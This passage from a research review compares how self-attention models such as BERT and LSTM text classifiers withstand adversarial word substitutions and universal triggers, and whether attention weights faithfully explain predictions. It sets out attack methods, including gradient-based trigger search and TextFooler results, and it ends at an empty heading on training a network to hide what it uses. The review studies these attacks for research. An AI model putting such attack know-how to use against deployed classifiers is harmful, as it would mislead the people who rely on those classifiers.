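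None of these results shows whether self-attention is more robust than recurrence. An LSTM has a finite Lipschitz constant for texts of a given length, because its gates and states stay within fixed limits. Yet the LSTM did not beat BERT in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, so having a finite constant on unrestricted inputs does not decide robustness. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, links these constants to attacks on single tokens, but the bounds it collects describe the worst case. Kim and colleagues also propose a form of self-attention that scores words by the distance between their vectors and does have a finite constant, but their upper bound on that constant grows slightly faster than √n, where n is the text length.

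### Random replacements in real texts

A more direct test is to replace words at random and count how often the label changes. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, did this for small Transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch. They first used strings of zeros and ones, and measured sensitivity as the chance that flipping one random bit changes the output. They trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Once both kinds fitted the labels perfectly, the Transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

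Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find this difference on real text, where Transformers did not end up measurably less sensitive than LSTMs. They tested two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB, by replacing each word ten times with a random word from the vocabulary. Their result agrees with Hsieh and colleagues' random attack, which succeeded on about 1% of reviews whichever model they attacked. On SST, the pre-trained RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate than either of the small networks. Pre-training may explain this, although RoBERTa is also far larger.

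Theory gives some reason to expect Transformers to have low sensitivity, at least on long inputs. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) notes that LSTMs can compute functions of any sensitivity, including parity, where changing any one bit changes the answer. A Transformer's sensitivity is limited as the input grows longer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains that on long inputs a Transformer can fit a highly sensitive function only with parameters so finely tuned that small changes to them spoil the result. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), a preference for less sensitive functions helps explain why Transformers cope with noisy inputs better than LSTMs on a few artificial tasks.

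These results may not apply to reviews of ordinary length. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) predicts that Transformers effectively cannot learn FIRST, a function that depends only on the first bit, but in its experiments Transformers learned it at practical lengths. Low sensitivity also isn't always desirable, because some one-word changes reverse a review's sentiment.

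### Changing the attention instead of the text

In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) altered the attention computation inside BERT instead of the text. They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: sentiment analysis of film reviews, comprehension of dialogues, logical reasoning, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. They then switched off about 1% of the connections between words in selected attention heads and checked whether BERT's answer changed.

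The attack could change nearly every correct answer on the three multiple-choice tasks and about a quarter on the sentiment task. A possible explanation is that the multiple-choice tasks are harder and depend on relations between distant words, whereas a few keywords are often enough to identify the sentiment of a review.

That explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways. BERT answered only 40% to 65% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 94% for sentiment, so many of its correct answers may have had only a narrow lead over the alternatives. The multiple-choice texts were also longer, so 1% of the connections was a larger number. Switching off connections at random changed most of the correct answers on the multiple-choice tasks but fewer than 1% on sentiment. The sentiment result is encouraging for defences such as dynamic attention that alter the weights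 on purpose.

An attacker who can only edit the text may be unable to produce these changes in attention, so the success rates don't measure robustness to changed words. They are still relevant to how such an attack works. Most experiments comparing attention with other designs use sentiment analysis or similar tasks. If small disturbances to attention seldom change the answer in those tasks, a successful word replacement probably works more through the content of the new word than through a shift in the attention weights.

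## Which properties of a dataset shrink or reverse the gain?

The gain shrinks most clearly on tasks that ask how two sentences relate. When Jin and colleagues attacked with TextFooler, BERT kept 3 to 13 percentage points more accuracy than an LSTM on single texts, but on sentence pairs it kept at most 2 points more than the better of two recurrent networks. The gain reversed in a study of universal triggers. A small self-attention network resisted the triggers better than an LSTM on three datasets, but once both used pretrained word vectors, it did worse on the two sentiment datasets. The evidence on text length is mixed, and claims about the number of classes and redundant cues are still largely conjecture.

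### One trigger for a whole dataset

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares three kinds of network using universal triggers, which are phrases that fool a classifier on many different texts. The LSTM has two layers and passes only its final state to the last layer. The convolutional network uses maximum pooling to reduce a text to 24 numbers. The self-attention network has one layer with five heads, followed by an attention layer that pools the result, so it differs from the LSTM in both encoder and pooling.

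The trigger consists of three words at the start of the text. The attacker chooses a target label, which was "negative" for SST-2 and Yelp and "Business" for AG News. For each trigger word, the attack computes the gradient g of the network's error on that label with respect to the word's vector. It then replaces the trigger word with the vocabulary word w whose vector e_w gives the lowest e_w·g, because that word should push the network furthest towards the target. The dot product only estimates this effect, so the attack repeats the step with the new words.

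The table shows the attack's success rate as a percentage of the test texts whose correct label is not the target label. The attack is an existing version that averages the gradient over a batch of texts. GloVe, FastText and BERT are pretrained vectors that Li and colleagues kept fixed during training.

| Dataset | Word vectors | LSTM | Convolutional | Self-attention | LSTM minus self-attention |
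|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | From scratch | 53 | 100 | 43 | 10 |
| | GloVe | 43 | 100 | 100 | −57 |
| | FastText | 85 | 100 | 100 | −15 |
| | BERT | 43 | 25 | 16 | 27 |
| Yelp | From scratch | 55 | 100 | 15 | 40 |
| | GloVe | 81 | 91 | 97 | −16 |
| | FastText | 58 | 100 | 98 | −40 |
| | BERT | 16 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| AG News | From scratch | 30 | 100 | 2 | 28 |
| | GloVe | 30 | 88 | 0 | 30 |
| | FastText | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
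| | BERT | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With word vectors learned from scratch, the self-attention network is harder to fool than the LSTM on every dataset. With GloVe vectors, the LSTM is harder to fool on both sentiment datasets, but the gap on AG News hardly changes. The effect of the dataset therefore depends on the word vectors.

The convolutional network's rates of 100% probably have to do with max pooling. If the trigger produces the largest value for a filter, that value reaches the last layer regardless of the rest of the review.

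AG News looks less like an exception when each network is judged by its most damaging attack. Li and colleagues also developed two attacks that need only one example text instead of a batch. With FastText vectors on AG News, one of these fooled the self-attention network on 38% of the texts, compared with 20% for the LSTM under its most damaging attack. On Yelp, the new attacks instead widened the gap between the networks trained from scratch. The success rate rose to 100% against the LSTM but stayed at 15% against the self-attention network.

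Li and colleagues conclude that the pretrained GloVe vectors have weaknesses of their own. One possible mechanism is that a network trained from scratch learns little about rare words, whose vectors stay close to their random starting values. In GloVe, rare words have vectors similar to those of more common words used in the same way, so whatever the network learns about "awful" also applies to dozens of words it has hardly seen. This gives the attacker more words that can change the classifier's prediction. But the same should happen on AG News, where GloVe made no difference, so this mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

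BERT's vectors lowered most of the rates, but they also change what the experiment compares. BERT is a self-attention encoder, so an LSTM that takes its vectors as input also relies on self-attention.

Triggers built against one network and reused on another give further evidence that datasets differ. Li and colleagues built triggers against an LSTM with FastText vectors, tried them on the self-attention network with GloVe vectors, and divided the resulting success rate by that of a direct attack. The ratio was 1.00 on SST-2, so the two networks seem to share weaknesses on that dataset although their word vectors differ. The ratio was only 0.05 on Yelp, where the reused triggers almost never worked on the self-attention network.

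### What three datasets cannot show

AG News has four classes, while the other two datasets have two, and its labels are topics instead of sentiments. Either difference could explain why GloVe did not reverse the order there, and so could the choice of "Business" as the target. Li and colleagues tried no other topic, so repeating the attack with the remaining three would be an easy check. Separating the effect of label type from that of the number of classes would take at least two more datasets, one with two topics and one with several grades of sentiment.

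Two further gaps make the rates hard to interpret. Li and colleagues give no clean accuracies, so a network may have a low rate because it learned little and seldom predicts the target label. They also do not say whether they removed texts that the network already assigned to the target label. If they kept those texts, ordinary errors count as successes. A network that mislabels 15% of positive sentences would then have a success rate of about 15% even if the trigger had no effect, which is close to the self-attention network's 16% on SST-2 with BERT vectors.

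### Words that predict a label

Li and colleagues believe that self-attention resists triggers because it relies less on what they call training data artifacts, words that correlate strongly with a label. They measure the correlation with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w, y) = log [p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y))]

Here p(w, y) is the observed probability that word w occurs with label y, and the denominator is the probability expected if the two were unrelated. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(w) gives log [p(y | w) / p(y)], which compares how common the label is among occurrences of the word with how common it is overall.

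The word "quickinfo" occurs 1,813 times in AG News, always in Business items. If a quarter of all items are Business items, its PMI with the Business label is log(1/0.25), or 1.39 with natural logarithms. "Horrible" occurs 4,158 times in Yelp, 4,136 of them in negative reviews. If half of all reviews are negative, its PMI with the negative label is log(0.995/0.5), or 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for other trigger words.

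| Word | Label | Occurrences with the label / all | PMI | Trigger built against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quickinfo | Business | 1,813 / 1,813 | 1.39 | LSTM |
| Spitzer | Business | 220 / 238 | 1.31 | Convolutional |
| Horrible | Negative | 4,136 / 4,158 | 0.69 | LSTM |
| inedible | Negative | 2,035 / 2,108 | 0.66 | LSTM |
| giving | Negative | 8,184 / 12,057 | 0.31 | LSTM |
| restrain | Negative | 8 / 41 | −0.94 | Self-attention |

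A word's PMI with a label is highest when every occurrence of the word carries that label. This maximum is 1.39 for Business and 0.69 for negative reviews. "Quickinfo" reaches it and "Horrible" almost does, but only "quickinfo" is spurious. It appears to be left over from web links to stock quotes, and deleting it would not change an item's topic. "Horrible" is a good reason to call a review negative. PMI alone can't be used to separate the two cases, because the counts contain no information about why a word and a label occur together.

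Li and colleagues write that they excluded sentiment words from the triggers, yet the ones that worked against the LSTM on Yelp include "Horrible" and "inedible". A glowing review that opens with "Horrible" is no longer clearly positive, so the LSTM's switch to "negative" is partly reasonable. The triggers used against the LSTM on AG News include "quickinfo" and "hellip" (the web code for three dots), which don't change an article's topic. The AG News gap of 30% against 2% is therefore better evidence than the larger gap on Yelp.

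The evidence that self-attention ignores correlated words is also thin. Li and colleagues list three words from triggers that worked against the self-attention network: "pleasurable", "mess" and "restrain". All three rarely occur with their target labels. Only one of the 30 occurrences of "mess" they count has the target label, which makes sense only if the target was "positive". A trigger that contains "mess" and makes the network classify reviews as positive doesn't exploit a correlation in the data, but its success doesn't suggest that the network interprets words sensibly either.

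### The five words that never worked

To test the idea directly, Li and colleagues tried each of five words with the highest PMI on SST-2 as a trigger. All five had a success rate of 0 against the self-attention network, compared with 10% to 20% against the LSTM and 10% to 50% against the convolutional network.

Several thousand words tie for first place in the PMI ranking behind this choice. "Feels" occurs 12 times in SST-2, always with the target label, so no word can have a higher PMI. Yet it ranks 3,665th, so the 3,664 words above it must have the same score. Most of them are probably very rare, since a word that occurs once always has the highest possible PMI with its label. The "top five" are therefore five of these tied words, and Li and colleagues do not name them. If the five were rare, none of the networks had much chance to learn them.

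The LSTM's rates of 10% to 20% may also be mostly ordinary errors, if Li and colleagues did not exclude those. Only the convolutional network's rates of 40% and 50%, for the fourth and fifth words, are clear evidence that the inserted word had an effect. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so Li and colleagues either rounded heavily or used few texts.

A longer trigger, three words chosen by gradient, did fool the same kind of network. It worked on 43% of SST-2 texts when the network had learned its word vectors from scratch, and on all of them when it used GloVe. Li and colleagues suggest that self-attention prevents shortcuts because each word's vector depends on the whole text. But an LSTM's states also depend on other words, so this property doesn't distinguish the two well. A much more informative test would use a few hundred frequent words with high PMI on all three datasets, and report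 spurious words and genuine cues separately.

### TextFooler on seven datasets

Jin and colleagues tested more datasets, but their comparison is less controlled because their BERT differs from their bidirectional LSTM in pre-training and size as well as in its encoder. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The LSTM and the convolutional network both used GloVe vectors. MR and IMDB contain film reviews, and "fake news" contains whole articles labelled real or fake.

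The middle columns show after-attack accuracy in per cent. BERT's lead over the LSTM is in percentage points with one standard error, calculated as if the two models' results were independent.

| Dataset | Average words | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT | BERT minus LSTM | Words changed, LSTM / BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 8.4 ± 1.1 | 14.9 / 16.7 |
| AG News | 43 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 12.5 | 8.7 ± 1.2 | 18.6 / 22.0 |
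| Yelp | 152 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 10.6 / 13.9 |
| IMDB | 215 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 ± 1.1 | 5.1 / 6.1 |
| Fake news | 885 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 19.3 | 2.9 ± 1.7 | 10.1 / 11.7 |

BERT is ahead on all five datasets, but its lead on IMDB is three times its lead on Yelp, although both are collections of long reviews with two labels. On fake news, the lead is less than two standard errors. Differences in clean accuracy don't explain this pattern, because it also appears in attack success rate, where BERT's advantage is 14.6 points on IMDB, 4.6 on Yelp and 2.3 on fake news.

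The datasets rank differently when the gain is measured by how many words the attack has to change. On Yelp, the attack had to change 31% more words to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM, the largest relative increase of the five datasets. The increase was 20% on IMDB and 12% on MR. Yet among the review datasets, Yelp is where BERT gains the least accuracy under attack. The two measures are likely to disagree when an attack succeeds almost every time, because both models' accuracy is then close to zero, even if one takes many more word changes to fool.

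Later attacks leave even less room for models to differ in accuracy. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate above 99% on several datasets against a BiLSTM, BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa model. At that rate, the only useful way to compare the models is by the number of edits or queries the attack needs.

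The choice of attack can also change how datasets rank. Under all three attacks by Yuan and colleagues, BERT had a larger advantage on AG News than on film reviews. But under TextFooler, its advantage in attack success rate is 9.1 points on AG News, slightly smaller than on MR and much smaller than on IMDB.

### Text length

In the table, BERT's lead does not follow a simple rule based on text length. It rises from 8 points on the shortest texts to 13 on IMDB, but Yelp and fake news do not fit this pattern. MR and IMDB are the most similar pair, since both contain film reviews with two labels. However, MR has 9,000 training texts and IMDB has 25,000, so the additional 5 points on IMDB could come from longer texts or from more training examples.

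A universal trigger should be less effective on longer texts because it makes up a smaller share of them. Three words added to the start make up about 2% of the resulting text for a Yelp review of average length, but about an eighth for a 20-word sentence. The self-attention network trained from scratch fits this expectation, with attack success rates of 15% on Yelp and 43% on SST-2. With GloVe, however, the rates were 97% and 100%, so longer text did not protect that network. The LSTM's rate was about the same on both datasets, although the effect of a trigger at the start should fade over a long review before it reaches the network's final state.

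The BODEGA benchmark would allow a cleaner test of the effect of text length, because length varies while the number of classes stays the same, although topic and writing style vary too. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built it from four misinformation tasks, each with two labels. According to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), the texts range from single sentences to Twitter threads and whole news articles. Przybyła and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM, BERT and the larger Transformer GEMMA. Their main finding was that attacks were up to 27% more successful on GEMMA than on BERT, so a newer and larger self-attention model can be easier to fool than an older one on the same task.

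To isolate the effect of length, researchers could cut IMDB reviews to 25, 50 and 100 words, discard those whose sentiment a reader can no longer recognise, and train an LSTM and a self-attention encoder on each version. They should test each model under two attack limits, a fixed number of changed words and a fixed share of the text. A 10% limit allows 2 changes in a 20-word sentence but 21 in a 215-word review, so the two limits could easily lead to opposite conclusions about length.

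### Sentence pairs

BERT's lead is smallest on entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues compared BERT with two recurrent networks, InferSent and ESIM, on the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets. SNLI consists of sentence pairs based on image captions. MultiNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data ("matched") and one with different kinds. The table shows accuracy after attack, in per cent.

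| Dataset | InferSent | ESIM | BERT | BERT minus ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | −1.1 ± 0.9 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 1.9 ± 1.3 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 6.9 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 ± 1.2 |

None of these differences is clearly larger than chance. BERT also gains almost nothing by the other measure, since the attack changed at most 5% more words to fool it than to fool ESIM. The two measures gave conflicting results on Yelp but consistent ones here, so entailment is the best-supported case of a dataset type that shrinks the gain. Hsieh and colleagues' synonym attack on MultiNLI gave a similar result, but BERT kept a 20-point advantage under their greedy attack.

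ESIM already contains attention, which matches each word of one sentence with related words in the other before a second LSTM reads the result. BERT's small lead over ESIM may therefore mean that both networks benefit from attention. InferSent encodes the two sentences separately, without this matching, and BERT leads it by 0.5 points on SNLI, 2.9 on matched MultiNLI and 1.4 on mismatched MultiNLI. These leads are still far smaller than BERT's lead on most single-text datasets.

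One explanation is that the sentences are short and nearly every word matters. On SNLI, the sentences that the attack altered average only 8 words. In a control experiment on BERT, Jin and colleagues changed about the same share of words but chose them at random. Accuracy fell by 30 points on SNLI, compared with 18 on MR and 13 on AG News, even though BERT's clean accuracy was higher on SNLI than on MR. They did not run the control on the recurrent networks, so the result helps explain why entailment is hard for BERT but not why BERT's lead disappears.

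Some changes also alter the correct answer. If the premise is that a kid is running, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not. Jin and colleagues' human judges gave altered texts the same label as the originals in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. BERT's remaining accuracy of a few points on SNLI may therefore understate its robustness, because some of its changed answers could have been right. The SNLI texts the judges saw were all built against BERT, so it is unknown whether the same applies to ESIM.

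Models also share more weaknesses on entailment than on reviews. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM, but 59.3% of the SNLI texts that had fooled ESIM. A transferred attack would make BERT look much safer on reviews than on entailment, even though a direct attack breaks it on both.

### Number of classes

More classes give an attacker who accepts any wrong label more ways to succeed. Suppose that an edit has a 10% chance of raising each wrong label's score above the correct label's, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds 10% of the time with two classes, 27% with four and 61% with ten. An attacker who needs one particular label, as in Li and colleagues' trigger attacks, gains nothing from the additional classes and may find the target harder to reach, because another wrong label may score highest.

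The first effect fits the results of Dang, Le and Le (2024), who studied Transformers in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*. They drew many small training sets from nine collections of text, fine-tuned models on them and measured the average success rate of four attacks. They then used 13 properties of each training set to predict the success rate. For BERT, the predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, even for collections that the predictor had not seen. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the training set had more classes and less often when it had a larger vocabulary. Average text length was one of the 13 properties, but not one of the four for which they report a clear relationship.

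These results are correlations across only nine datasets, regardless of how many samples Dang and colleagues drew from them. A dataset with many classes may also have shorter texts or finer distinctions between labels. Their account of class separation is also hard to follow, because they link greater vulnerability to well-separated classes in one place and attribute it to overlapping classes in another.

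Most importantly, Dang and colleagues attacked only Transformers. If more classes make BERT easier to fool, they may do the same to an LSTM, in which case BERT's lead would stay the same. Dang and colleagues did train a small convolutional network on the training sets, but only to use its error rate as one of the 13 properties. Attacking that network too would have shown how BERT's lead over it varies across datasets.

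The idea that attention helps more when there are many classes comes from image recognition. *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a version that adds attention modules, which weight image regions and the outputs of filters. Under the weakest gradient attack, accuracy changed as follows (in per cent):

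| Dataset | Classes | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| Fashion MNIST | 10 | 42.4 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 13.4 | 19.3 |

Attention made the network easier to fool on both datasets with ten classes and harder to fool on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Agrawal and colleagues suggest the number of classes as a possible reason. But CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and they report only one network with attention and one without for each dataset. The benefit on CIFAR-100 was also small in absolute terms. After 20 steps of a stronger attack, the network with attention misclassified 97% of the images and the one without it misclassified all of them.

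This is only an analogy for text, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, and the modules in ResNet-50 do not pool a sequence of word states. The text results also don't show the same pattern. Li and colleagues' self-attention network, trained from scratch, had a larger lead on Yelp, which has two classes, than on AG News, which has four.

Topic and sentiment tasks can also respond differently to the same training method. In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022), training on altered and mixed texts made topic classifiers more robust but did not reliably do the same for sentiment classifiers, even when it improved their accuracy on new texts. Comparing a two-class sentiment dataset with a four-class topic dataset therefore can't isolate the effect of the number of classes. Merging the four topics of AG News into two would isolate it, because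 the texts would stay the same. The experiment would need to train an LSTM and a self-attention encoder on both versions and let the attacker aim for any wrong label.

### Redundant cues

A text has redundant cues if several words independently support its label. "Delicious, friendly, cheap" is still praise without "cheap". Redundancy should make any classifier more robust, but an attention layer could reduce this benefit. Suppose a review contains five equally strong positive cues, each worth +1, and an attacker can turn a cue into −1. Under plain averaging, each cue has a weight of 0.2, so the score is still 0.2 after two changes and becomes negative only after the third. If attention gives one cue a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, changing that one cue lowers the score to −0.2.

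By this reasoning, attention would do the most harm in texts with many cues, if it concentrates on a few of them. In a text with only one cue, both designs depend on the same word. It is not known whether trained networks behave this way, because the studies compare datasets without counting the cues in each text.

Some results suggest that redundancy varies a good deal between datasets. In Jin and colleagues' random control, accuracy fell least on AG News, although it had the largest share of words changed. Redundancy may explain the small loss, because news items often contain several words that indicate the same topic, such as a company, a share price and a quarterly result. The dataset's four classes and different writing style may also matter.

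The results on fake news are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real. Fake articles may contain many separate signs that they are fake, all of which an attacker would have to remove, while adding one suspicious phrase may be enough to make a real article look fake. If so, redundancy can differ between labels as well as between datasets, and an average over both labels hides the difference. BERT's lead on fake news could then be small because fake articles are hard to attack on all three networks.

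A cue that remains after an attack helps only if the classifier uses it. Przybyła and colleagues describe a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left", which their BiLSTM classified as propaganda with 95% certainty. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the classification, even though "hysteria" remained.

Researchers could test the effect of redundancy by adding sentiment cues to the same texts. They would take short reviews with one clear sentiment word, add one, two or four sentences that express the same opinion in other words, and attack two LSTMs, one with average pooling and one with an attention layer. If attention makes less use of redundant cues, the averaging network should gain more robustness from each added sentence. The attacker would have to be limited to the same number of word changes in every text, since a limit that grew with text length would cancel part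 of the effect.

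## Do attention weights show which words the classifier depends on?

Attention weights are only a rough guide to the words a classifier depends on, and they are least reliable when the network mixes information between words before weighting them. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of film reviews by attention weight and by influence on the prediction. The two rankings agreed on about 83% of word pairs in a network that processes each word separately, and on about 69% in a BiLSTM, which mixes information between words. Chance agreement would be 50%. If the weights don't track what drives a classifier's predictions, a large weight on a spurious feature such as the name "Spielberg" doesn't show that the classifier relies on it.

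### Attention compared with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace used two measures of influence. One is the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other is how much the output changes when they delete the word. They compared both with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words in a text:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

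τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2. The table shows averages, or a range of averages where they differ between labels. Both networks have an attention layer, but the second network computes each word's vector from that word alone.

| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, deletion | Separate words, gradient |
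|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
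| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

On hockey and baseball posts, the BiLSTM's attention weights are almost unrelated to either measure, although the network classifies the posts well. Some of the second network's agreement is built in, because a word's gradient is proportional to its attention weight when the attention weights are held fixed. But the second network's τ is also higher with deletion, by about 0.375 on average.

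Most words in a review hardly matter, so their importance ranking is arbitrary, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accept this but point out that, except on SNLI, gradients and deletion agree with each other much better than attention agrees with either. Irrelevant words should have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion too. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention ranks the few most important words correctly, which would be enough to find a spurious feature.

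### Removing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the items with the highest attention weights. They trained classifiers with five or ten labels on Yahoo Answers questions and on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. They set the weight of one item to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and checked whether the label changed. In the networks they discuss most fully, the items are whole sentences, which a recurrent network first turns into vectors.

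Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the label more often than removing a random sentence. In 8% to 12% of the texts, the label changed when the most-attended sentence was removed but not when a random one was. The reverse happened in 1% to 3%. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the label, even though the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences.

The formula for an attention layer helps to explain this. As before, the score z is the average of the items' contributions v_j, weighted by a_j. Removing item j and rescaling the rest changes the score by

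Δz = a_j (z − v_j) / (1 − a_j)

If v_j equals z, removing item j changes nothing, even if it had half the attention weight. This can happen when the text contains redundant cues or when a recurrent network has spread the same information over all its states.

Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the label changed. They ordered the items either by attention weight or by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In every network whose encoder mixes words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. The attention order often needed fewer removals than a random order, but in many networks that weighted words directly, the label stayed the same even after a large share of the text was removed.

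Attacks that choose words by attention weight have also had mixed results. They worked well on Hsieh and colleagues' LSTM but poorly on Hotoğlu and colleagues' spam filter.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

Each hidden state of a BiLSTM can contain information from every word in the text, but a chart of attention weights assigns each weight to the word at that position. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mismatch explains the BiLSTM's low correlations.

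Serrano and Smith tested the idea by changing the encoder. With a convolutional encoder, where each position contains information only from its close neighbours, the label changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. With no encoder, the label changed even sooner, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. But random removals also changed the label sooner, which shows that the classifiers were more fragile without an encoder. Comparing attention with gradients within each network therefore gives better evidence than counting removals.

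Training can also reduce the mixing. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes recurrent networks trained with extra objectives, such as predicting masked words, that tie each hidden state more closely to its own word. On the newsgroup task, shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary network's score by 14 points and lowered the score of the network trained to predict masked words by 66. On SST, the drops were 5 and 16 points with one form of attention, but with another form the extra objective made no such difference. When the objective works, the prediction depends more on the attention weights, as we would expect if mixing had been the problem.

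In a Transformer, every layer mixes the positions again. As a simple example, suppose that in each layer a position keeps half of its own vector and fills the other half with an equal average of all n vectors. After L layers, the share that still comes from its own word is

1/2^L + (1 − 1/2^L)/n

Suppose each layer spreads attention evenly over a six-word review and gives equal weight to a position's existing vector and the attention output. The share of a position's vector that comes from its own word is then 58% after one layer, 38% after two and 17% after twelve, when every other word contributes the same share. In this example, we could learn almost nothing about "enjoyed" from a last-layer attention weight of 0.9 on its position. Real attention is less even, so positions keep more of their own words, but an attention weight in a deep layer still can't be read as the weight on the word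 at that position.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They shuffled the weights of trained BiLSTMs, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", yet the predicted probability of "positive" was 0.01 with both. They found very different substitutes for many texts and concluded that attention does not explain the prediction. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words identify the disease and moving weight away from them changes the prediction.

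In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply that the search for substitute attention weights is too unconstrained. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and countless ways of weighting them give the same probability. Confident predictions make the search even easier. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, and any score below about −3.9 keeps the probability within the permitted change of 0.01. The substitute weights may also be ones the network would never produce, because it computes its weights from the text.

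They therefore trained complete alternative networks to reproduce the original LSTM's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked on all four datasets they tried. On IMDB, the alternative had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right.) The average distance between the two networks' attention weights was 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. On SST, the distance was 0.51, and the F1 scores were again nearly the same. Jain and Wallace's claim holds under this stricter test, though the alternative weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found.

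Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights contain useful information about words. They trained a simple network that sees each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from other sources. The table shows the network's F1 scores, and the weights in the last column come from the alternative networks.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
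|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on every dataset, and helped it more than weights it learned for itself. The alternative weights were far worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB. So ordinary training gives higher weights to words that are informative about the label, which we would not expect if the weights were arbitrary.

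The simple network shows that the attention weights mark words that help predict the label, such as "Spielberg" in a dataset of film reviews, but the LSTM may not depend on those words. The alternative networks show only that two networks can give the same predictions on ordinary texts with very different attention weights. Because they are different networks, their attention can't show that the first LSTM's weights misrepresent how that LSTM works.

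The first two columns of the table are also relevant to robustness. Fixing the LSTM's attention weights to be equal lowered the score by only 0.009 on SST and 0.004 on AG News. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and the newsgroup posts from the later tests because a network that hardly needs attention is poorly suited to studying what attention explains.

Results may differ for tasks that match two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training alternative networks failed to produce different attention on question answering and entailment. Such alternatives may still exist, but the failure is a reason not to extend the findings on reviews to every task.

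Part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide one of several possible explanations, and that some uses require only a plausible explanation, one that convinces people. Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the network reached its answer. Finding spurious features requires a faithful explanation, because a merely plausible one can make a classifier look better than it is. If the weights highlight "wonderful" while the prediction depends on "Spielberg", a reader will trust the classifier for the wrong reason.

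### Training a network to hide what it uses

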